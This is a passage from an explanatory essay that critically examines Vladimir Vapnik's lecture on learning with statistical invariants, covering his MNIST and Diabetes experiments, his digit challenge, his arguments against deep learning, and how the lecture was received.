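Vapnik also used the Diabetes dataset to show how one might find a new predicate. He searched the patients' body-mass index and glucose levels for a region where the existing solution violated an invariant. He drew a box around that region and defined a predicate that equals 1 for patients inside it and 0 for everyone else. As an invented example, suppose the box contains 40 training patients, 25 of whom have diabetes, but the predicted probabilities for all 40 add up to only 20. The new invariant requires a total of 25, so the method must raise its predictions inside the box while still satisfying the earlier invariants.

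With the box, the error fell from 22.73% to 22.07%. In a test set of 206, that is about one patient, far too few to distinguish from chance. It is also unclear which solution the box improved, because one slide lists the 22.73% for the V-matrix with invariants and the next lists it for least squares with invariants.

Vapnik compares this procedure with the way physicists discover laws of nature. They look for a situation where observations contradict the existing theory, then build a new theory that removes the contradiction and still agrees with the observations the old one fit. He considers finding the contradiction the hardest part.

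The steps are similar, but a successful physical theory usually makes predictions well beyond the case that prompted it. The box corrects the total for one group of patients but doesn't explain why the earlier solution misjudged them. The search may not require human insight either, since Kearns, Roth and Ryu's algorithm automates a similar search.

### An independent test of a related method

Zhu and colleagues developed a kind of invariant that needs less computation on large data sets, and tested their own variant of Vapnik and Izmailov's method, Learning Using Statistical Invariants (LUSI). The variant first groups nearby training points into clusters. It then assigns each cluster one invariant, with a predicate that is larger where the data are denser, and minimizes the squared violations of the invariants plus a penalty on the size of the solution.

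This objective has no separate term for fitting individual labels. It therefore resembles the extreme case in which Vapnik puts nearly all the weight on the invariants, but its predicates come from the positions of the points rather than from any understanding of the problem. The number of clusters is adjustable. If each point forms its own cluster and all the predicate values are 1, the method becomes least squares.

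For linear classifiers, Zhu and colleagues compared the variant with four kinds of SVM on 13 data sets and counted 11 wins for it. Two of these were ties in accuracy that they decided by training time. In the other nine, the variant beat the next best method by 0.02 to 1.64 percentage points. It came last of the five on the two data sets where it lost. On one of these, Vowel, its accuracy was 94.58%, compared with 97.31% for a standard SVM.

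The variant's clearest advantage is speed. On the largest of the 13 datasets, with 17,887 examples, it trained in 0.2 seconds, while the standard SVM took 20 seconds and the V-matrix method ran out of memory. The comparison doesn't include Vapnik and Izmailov's original LUSI method, so it can't show whether the variant is more accurate than the original.

It does test the V-matrix separately, because two of the four competing methods are a least-squares SVM and a version of it that uses the V-matrix. On the 12 data sets where both methods produced a result, the V-matrix helped on eight, always by less than half a point, made no difference on two and hurt on two. With a Gaussian kernel the differences can be larger: the V-matrix gained 2 points on Echo, which has 131 examples, but lost 1 point on Hepatitis, which has 155. These results fit Vapnik's description of the V-matrix as a small improvement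 better than they fit the labels on his slides.

### Neural networks on 1,000 digits

For neural networks, Vapnik used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. He asked a group with a good network to add invariants to it. They trained on only 1,000 images, 100 of each digit, and left out the V-matrix, so any gain came from the invariants.

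The first test used the predicate $\varphi=1$ with what appears to be a weight of 0.05. If $e_i$ is the error on image $i$, the network then propagates

$$\hat e_i=0.95\,e_i+0.05\sum_j e_j,$$

where the sum covers the images in the same batch. The batches contained six images each, which is fewer than one per digit on average, so the total in any single batch is a very noisy guide to the total for the whole training set.

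The second test used the predicate $\int u(x^1,x^2)\cos(2\pi x^1)\,dx^1dx^2$, where $u$ is the brightness of the image at each position. The cosine is positive near the left and right edges and negative in the middle, so a wide 0 scores higher than a narrow 1. The third test used 16 such predicates, which combine four horizontal and four vertical cosine patterns.

Vapnik gives only error rates. If the test set is the standard 10,000 images and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between two error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is $\sqrt{(p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2))/10{,}000}$.

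| Predicates | Plain network | With invariants | Gain in points | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varphi=1$ | 3.1% | 2.9% | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| One cosine | 3.4% | 3.3% | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 16 cosines | 3.4% | 2.8% | 0.6 | 0.25 |

Only the gain from 16 cosines clearly exceeds the sampling error, and it is about two and a half times as large. The calculation may be too strict because both networks classified the same images. If they made mostly the same mistakes, a smaller difference could be meaningful, but checking this would require knowing how many images only one network got wrong.

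The plain network's error varies between tests, which is a more serious concern. It is 3.1% in the first test and 3.4% in the other two, although the slides list the same number of images and the same batch size. This 0.3-point difference is larger than the gains from $\varphi=1$ and from the single cosine. Compared with the 3.1% result, even the 16 cosines reduce the error by only 0.3 points.

Vapnik nevertheless calls the improvement from one "stupid cosine" a success and suggests one could use 1,600 invariants instead of 16. With only 1,000 training images, that many exact invariants could force the solution to reproduce the training labels.

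### The challenge

At the end of the lecture, Vapnik challenges the audience to find a small set of predicates that gives an error of about 0.5% on MNIST with 600 training images, 60 per digit. Deep networks reach that error with all 60,000 training images, 6,000 per digit. His own best result, with 1,000 training images, is an error of 2.8%.

The predicates he suggests start from the fact that a 3 remains a 3 when someone shifts, tilts or stretches it slightly. For a small transformation of this kind, the new image is approximately

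$$u+\sum_{k=1}^{6}a_kL_ku,$$

where each $L_k$ is a Lie derivative, an operator that gives the rate at which every pixel changes under one basic transformation, and $a_k$ is the amount of that transformation. For a horizontal shift, $L_1=\partial/\partial x^1$, the difference in brightness between horizontal neighbours. For a rotation, $L_3=x^2\,\partial/\partial x^1-x^1\,\partial/\partial x^2$. The others are a vertical shift, a change of scale, and two distortions that stretch the image in one direction while squeezing it in another.

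Vapnik proposes using the images $L_ku$ themselves as predicates, so that a solution "keeps invariants with respect to Lie transformations." But the resulting invariants don't require the method to give a digit and its shifted copy the same probability. They concern totals over the original training images, and they follow from a simpler predicate that he has already introduced. Because $L_k$ is linear,

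$$\sum_i(y_i-f(x_i))\,L_ku_i=L_k\sum_i(y_i-f(x_i))\,u_i.$$

If the centre-of-mass invariant, $\varphi(x)=x$, holds for every pixel, the sum on the right is zero, so the Lie invariants hold automatically. The same is true of the cosine predicates, which are also weighted sums of pixels. These predicates could still be useful for selecting a few combinations of pixels, which would avoid coming close to copying the labels. Imposing the centre-of-mass invariant for every pixel could come close to doing so, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels, more than the 600 examples in the challenge.

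Tangent distance makes fuller use of the transformations. To compare two images, it adjusts each of them by small shifts, rotations and stretches until they are as close as possible, and then measures the remaining difference:

$$d(u_1,u_2)=\min_{a,b}\left\|u_1+\sum_{k=1}^6a_kL_ku_1-u_2-\sum_{k=1}^6b_kL_ku_2\right\|.$$

A 3 and a slightly tilted copy of it may differ in many pixels but have a tangent distance near zero. The tangent distance from a fixed reference image can therefore serve as a predicate that small changes like this barely affect. This predicate isn't a weighted sum of pixels, so the centre-of-mass invariant doesn't imply it.

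Vapnik thinks the general idea behind good image predicates is symmetry, which he also measures with tangent distance. He turns the image upside down by reversing the order of its rows, then calculates its distance from the original. The distance is small for a 3 and large for a 7. Reversing the columns tests for left-right symmetry, and reversing both tests for what he calls antisymmetry, which an S has. No single measure is enough, since 0, 3 and 8 all change little when turned upside down. Left-right symmetry separates the 3 from the other two, but telling 0 from 8 requires something else, such as the number of holes.

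On Fridman's podcast, Vapnik said he thought he knew invariants that would work. But the network tests in the lecture use only the constant and the cosines, so they provide no evidence about tangent distance or symmetry.

Whether a method meets the challenge depends on what it may use besides the 600 labelled images. A method that also trains on the other 59,400 images without their labels, or starts from a network trained on different pictures, learns from far more than 600 examples. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the 600 images, requires only the knowledge that small changes to an image don't change which digit it shows. Vapnik seems to allow this, because he mentions such "clones" when he sets the challenge.

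Michael Nielsen compared some of these options in exploratory notes on even smaller samples of MNIST. His accuracies below are for models trained on ten images per digit and tested on 10,000 others.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SVM with a Gaussian kernel | 75.46% |
| Network trained on 1.28 million other images, then adapted | 82.95% |
| The same, with shifted copies | 84.66% |
| Convolutional network | 86.53% |
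| Convolutional network, with shifted copies | 92.07% |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so its design already reflects that a shape can appear in different places. The shifted copies, each moved by one pixel, still reduced its error from 13.5% to 7.9%. With only five images per digit, they brought its accuracy to 84.38%, almost as high as with ten per digit and no copies. The knowledge that a small shift doesn't change a digit also helped more than pretraining on over a million unrelated pictures. With one image per digit, however, the copies slightly lowered accuracy, from 56.91% to 55.25%. Nielsen made little effort to tune the methods and warns against treating the SVM and other simple baselines as a serious comparison.

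These results support Vapnik's belief that a little knowledge can replace many examples, although here the knowledge was built into the network's design and the training images, without any predicates. Nielsen conjectured that an accuracy above 99.5% should be possible with ten images per digit. Vapnik's challenge sets the same target but allows six times as many images.

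## The case against deep learning and how the lecture was received

Vapnik's case against deep learning begins with data. The bound on test error shows that a low training error gives a low test error when there are enough examples, and Vapnik thinks this led the field to conclude, too narrowly, that learning means collecting examples and fitting them. The allowance in the bound depends on $e$, roughly the VC dimension $h$ divided by the number of examples $\ell$, so cutting the VC dimension to a hundredth lowers the bound as much as collecting a hundred times as many examples. This is the reasoning behind his challenge to match, with 600 digits, what networks achieve with 60,000. On Fridman's podcast, recorded the day after the lecture, he called 60,000 examples "unacceptable", however low the error. The equivalence is only a motivation, because the bound doesn't cover sets of functions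 that the labels have helped to narrow.

He had held this view since at least 2015, when he spoke at a conference in Berlin organized by the Russian search company Yandex. Zachary Lipton, a doctoral student who worked on deep learning, described the talk in KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015). Vapnik said that ideas come either from God, who is clever, or from the devil, who is not, and that in his own career the devil had always appeared as brute force. He acknowledged that deep learning solved practical problems well, but thought that it and big data resembled brute force. He and Nathan Intrator of Tel Aviv University argued that a baby doesn't need billions of labelled examples. Lipton didn't agree that deep learning is necessarily brute force, but he accepted that a field may have grown lazy if it needs gigantic datasets to learn what should take only hundreds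 of examples.

An audience member asked whether evolution was a brute-force algorithm, and Vapnik declined to guess. The answer affects the comparison between babies and neural networks. If evolution's long search has built useful knowledge into the infant brain, then a baby learning from a few labelled examples should be compared with a network that has already trained on other data.

### Architecture as an admissible set

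Vapnik argues that designing a neural network means choosing an admissible set of functions. The number of layers and the connections between them determine which functions the network can compute, and training searches only among those. He told Fridman that he has nothing against the networks themselves, but he objects to how people choose the set, saying, "You did it by hand." He wants designers to name a property the solution should have and derive the set of functions from it.

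Vapnik makes an exception for convolution, which rests on the clear idea that a shifted digit is still the same digit. He credits it to Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks for reading digits, and says that nobody has added anything as clear in the 25 years since. In the lecture he describes the whole convolutional network as "one predicate".

Convolution does shrink the set of functions enormously. A layer that connects all 784 pixels of an MNIST image to 576 outputs has 451,584 weights. A convolutional layer that computes the same number of outputs with one filter of five by five pixels has 25. But this restriction is not a predicate in the lecture's technical sense. The convolution predicate on Vapnik's slides is

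$$\varphi(u)=\iint u(x^1,x^2)\,g(x^1-a,\,x^2-b)\,dx^1dx^2,$$

which measures how strongly an image $u$ matches a pattern $g$ placed at the point $(a,b)$. The invariant for this predicate, like the Lie invariants, fixes only a total over the training images. In a convolutional layer, when a digit moves, the output moves with it, even for images outside the training set. The network also learns the pattern from examples, while Vapnik's method requires someone to supply it.

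### One layer or many

Vapnik's most mathematical argument against depth uses the representer theorem, which gives the best function as the sum $\sum_i a_iK(x_i,x)$. A network with a single layer of kernel units can compute this sum. He concludes that the optimal solution belongs to a one-layer network and that deep networks may not be the best idea. On the podcast he added that neural networks compute only piecewise linear functions. He called these a small part of the much richer space for which he has an exact solution.

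The theorem gives the best function in the space of a chosen kernel. It doesn't show that this function is better than those outside the space, or that the kernel is better than another. The space also doesn't always contain the functions that networks compute. With a Gaussian kernel, every function in the space is infinitely smooth, so the space contains no piecewise linear function with a kink. Functions in the space can approximate such a function arbitrarily closely on any bounded region, but their norms may be so large that the bound $C$ excludes them.

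How well a kernel method learns can depend heavily on its kernel. Suppose each object has 1,000 independent random measurements, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and belongs to class 1 when two particular measurements agree. There are 499,500 possible pairs, and the products $x_jx_k$ for different pairs are uncorrelated. A kernel method with $\ell$ examples can only combine the $\ell$ functions $K(x_i,x)$, and these functions don't depend on which pair determines the labels. On average over all pairs, even the best combination captures at most $\ell/499{,}500$ of the variation in the labels, or about 2% with 10,000 examples.

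A network with adjustable units can represent the rule exactly with two of them, $\max(0,x_j+x_k)$ and $\max(0,-x_j-x_k)$. Their sum is 2 when the measurements agree and 0 when they differ. Training still has to find the right pair, which it can do by changing what each unit responds to. The two methods differ here because the network learns its representation, the set of functions it combines, while the kernel method starts with a fixed one. The number of layers doesn't explain the difference, since this network also has only one layer of units before the final sum.

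Deep networks repeat this step, so later units build on what earlier ones learned. The last layer computes a weighted sum of learned functions $h_j(x)$, which is the same as a one-layer kernel method with the kernel $\sum_jh_j(x)h_j(x')$. One layer is enough with the right kernel, and the earlier layers are a way of finding that kernel.

Vapnik replies that predicates supply what the kernel lacks, because a smart enough predicate gives the optimal coefficients. But those coefficients are optimal only for the given kernel. Predicates change the coefficients $a_i$ without adding any functions to the sum, and the 2% limit holds for the best possible coefficients. Even the predicate $x_jx_k$ for the correct pair, which contains the whole answer, cannot raise the solution above that limit. Someone who knew the pair could instead build that knowledge into the kernel, using $1+x_jx_kx'_jx'_k$, and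 learn the rule from a handful of examples.

Research on very wide networks offers some evidence about the value of learned representations. In the neural tangent kernel limit, as the layers become ever wider, each weight moves so little during training that the network behaves like a kernel method with a fixed kernel. The machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou (2023) said in a seminar at the Collège de France that networks set up this way do not perform well. He said the same of the mean-field limit, in which the representation does change, so a fixed kernel can't be the only reason for the poor results.

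### Why very large networks generalize

Ordinary image networks do well on new images when trained with real labels, although the bound from Part 1 seems to support Vapnik's suspicion of large networks. A network's VC dimension usually grows at least in proportion to its number of weights, so the bound exceeds 100% for a network with millions of weights and 60,000 training examples. Ordinary image networks can also learn randomly assigned labels perfectly, which shows that they have ample capacity to overfit.

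Part of the explanation is that training doesn't choose at random among the functions that fit the data. Suppose a linear model with two weights is trained on a single example, $x=(3,4)$, with target 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy $3w_1+4w_2=1$, including $(0.12,\,0.16)$ and $(3,\,-2)$. If gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from zero, it can move only along the direction of the example, so it arrives at $(0.12,\,0.16)$, the shortest solution. For a similar input, $(3,5)$, these weights predict 1.16, while $(3,\,-2)$ predicts −1.

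The same happens with a million weights. This fits Vapnik's theory well, because his second theorem limits the VC dimension of linear rules by the length of $w$, regardless of the number of measurements. In effect, training is biased toward the inner subsets of a structure that nobody specified. This bias also helps explain why test error often rises as the number of weights approaches the number of examples, then falls again as the network grows further. With more weights, more exact fits are possible, and some of them are smoother. In deep networks the bias depends on the architecture and the details of training, and it is harder to describe than a bound on length.

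Some researchers doubt that classical statistics is the right standard for deep learning. The Windows on Theory blog post *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* compares fitting a statistical model with teaching a student a mathematical skill, and argues that deep learning uses old statistical terms for a radically different process. One reason to take this seriously is that Vapnik's theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same source. A network that trains on general text and then answers questions about medicine doesn't meet that assumption.

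### Imitation and understanding

Vapnik would object to deep learning even if deep networks worked perfectly. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation. Vapnik thinks this gave the field the wrong goal, because a machine can imitate intelligent behaviour without anyone learning what intelligence is. On the podcast he called engineering an imitation of human activity in which it doesn't matter how the device works. In 2015 he had compared studying machine learning to building a Stradivarius, and practical engineering to playing the violin. According to KDnuggets, he thinks many people in deep learning have a fine feeling for data but don't truly know what they are doing.

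The distinction is clear for researchers, who can build a network that reads digits without being able to explain how it does so. It is less clear when Vapnik applies it to the machine, because he also measures intelligence by performance. He said that beating the digit record with 100 or 200 times fewer examples would require intelligence. When Fridman said he didn't understand images of digits, Vapnik answered that being able to recognize them "means that you understand". By that standard, a network that recognizes digits would also understand them. Fridman objected that he didn't know how he recognized them, and Vapnik replied that by understanding he meant a grasp of predicates such as symmetry, though he could not formulate them all himself.

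### From Plato to Propp

Vapnik connects predicates to Plato's philosophy, which distinguishes a world of ideas from the world of things that reflect them. He identifies predicates with the ideas and invariants with their projections onto particular data. For instance, the degree of left-right symmetry is a single predicate that produces different invariants for digits and for faces. He told Fridman that he had not understood Plato until he began to think about weak convergence.

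Vapnik next turns to Hegel, who held that what is rational is real and what is real is rational. Vapnik reads this as describing the connection between the two worlds, although he admitted on the podcast that he didn't know what Hegel meant by "reasonable". He then cites the physicist Eugene Wigner, who wrote in 1960 about the "unreasonable effectiveness" of mathematics in the natural sciences, and infers that equations contain knowledge of reality. But Wigner regarded this success as a mystery and was writing about physics, so his essay gives little reason to expect equally simple laws for handwriting.

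Vapnik's last example gives him hope that a few predicates are enough. In *Morphology of the Folktale* (1928), the Russian scholar Vladimir Propp described 31 elements from which Russian folktales are built. Early ones include a family member leaving home, a warning to the hero and the hero's disobedience. The last is a wedding. Others later applied the scheme to films and television series. Vapnik calls the elements predicates and suggests that a similarly small number describes two-dimensional images.

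Even a short list of 31 elements, each either present or absent, allows more than two billion combinations. Using few predicates also has a statistical advantage. With 60 examples in a class, the average of a predicate typically lies within about 13% of a standard deviation of its true value. Vapnik told Fridman that for this purpose he needs only the ordinary law of large numbers, although he added that the idea still lacks bounds. With thousands of predicates, however, some averages would be far off by chance. Since the method still uses the data to pick its final function, a guarantee about test error would also need more than the ordinary law.

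Propp's list is weaker evidence that good predicates for images exist. A predicate in the lecture is a function that a computer can evaluate, but someone has to understand the story to decide whether a hero has disobeyed a warning. Vapnik met the same difficulty with images. He has a formula for symmetry, but he said he didn't know how to formalize "structure", which he named as another likely predicate. When Fridman pointed out that the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss had analysed narratives differently, Vapnik replied that this would simply be another set of predicates. If several sets work equally well, though, Propp's success is little evidence for a single world of ideas.

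Vapnik's more direct evidence comes from an experiment with a professor of Russian poetry. By his recollection, she described between 50 and 100 images of digits using only the imagery of Russian poems. His group then gave a learning algorithm both the images and her descriptions during training, and he said that it did "much better", but he gave no error rates. The result suggests that a person can put useful information about digits into words, but she wrote a separate description for each image rather than a dozen universal predicates.

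### Fridman's objections and the language question

On the podcast, Fridman disputed the claim that deep learning had added nothing as clear as convolution. He mentioned attention, a mechanism that gives some parts of a network's input more weight than others, and said that designing such architectures was an engineering achievement in itself. Vapnik did not discuss attention, but answered that all neural networks are piecewise linear functions and that it would be better to choose the set of functions by stating its invariants. Attention is not piecewise linear, because it multiplies quantities computed from the input by one another and applies an exponential function to some of them.

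Fridman also asked repeatedly whether a machine could find good predicates. Vapnik said that he didn't know but doubted it, because any function in a Hilbert space can be a predicate and nothing marks the useful ones in advance. He agreed that a machine could carry out the search that had led him to the Diabetes box, but he also called that search "brute force" and was not sure it would find the smartest predicates. Logic alone would not find them either, he said, because "you should know reality." People face the same infinite choice of predicates. They can also draw on experience of the world, but Vapnik gave no argument that a machine could not acquire it.

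Vapnik expected that anyone who solved his digit-recognition challenge would "immediately" understand more general images, because he thought only a universal idea could work with so few training examples. Fridman objected that photographs show a three-dimensional world and that interpreting them may take common sense. Vapnik conceded that photographs might need different predicates, perhaps many more, and said he preferred to start with a problem he understood. The two agreed that it was unclear how much digit recognition would help with general intelligence.

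Vapnik had the least to offer on language. After the lecture, a student asked which predicates he would recommend for classifying text. Vapnik said that natural language was very complicated and that he didn't know. He advised starting with simple images and going step by step. On the podcast, he called language too big a problem for him and "not for our century".

Deep networks reached language much sooner. By late 2026, networks trained on vast amounts of text could hold conversations, write software and prove long-open conjectures. Nobody had to give them a list of predicates for grammar or meaning, which counts against the expectation that progress depends on people finding predicates by hand. Vapnik could still call the method brute force, because these networks are trained on far more text than any person reads. Their success doesn't settle his claim about understanding. He had also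 expected engineering to achieve more than it already had, telling Fridman, "I believe that it will be done even more."

### Viewers and researchers

There is little written record of how viewers reacted to the lecture. A third-party copy of YouTube's data lists 69,162 views for the lecture, on a channel with 4.8 million subscribers. The note-sharing site Glasp lists 48,100 views for the podcast. Both counts are undated.

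Academic uptake has also been modest. The journal's page for Vapnik's 2019 article of the same title lists 26 papers that cite it, while Fridman put citations of all Vapnik's work at more than 200,000. The comparison may understate interest in the method, because researchers may cite his papers with Izmailov instead. Most researchers who used the method changed it, as Zhu and colleagues did, or incorporated it into an older framework, as Mukhopadhyay did.

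Liu, Fokoué and Krutz (2025) give the most critical assessment in *Learning Using Statistical Invariants*, based on theoretical analysis and numerical experiments. They found that the predicates mainly constrain the model's output and do not effectively narrow the set of admissible functions. The improvements were marginal and appeared only under specific conditions. These results fit the fact that invariants restrict only the predictions at the training points, so they can affect predictions on new objects only through the kernel and the norm bound, or through a network's architecture.

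Vapnik offers no way to recognize a good predicate before trying it, so his supporters could blame any failure on a poor choice of predicates. Liu and colleagues still called the method a "timely and important step" toward building knowledge of a problem into learning, and they recommended further work on its formulation.
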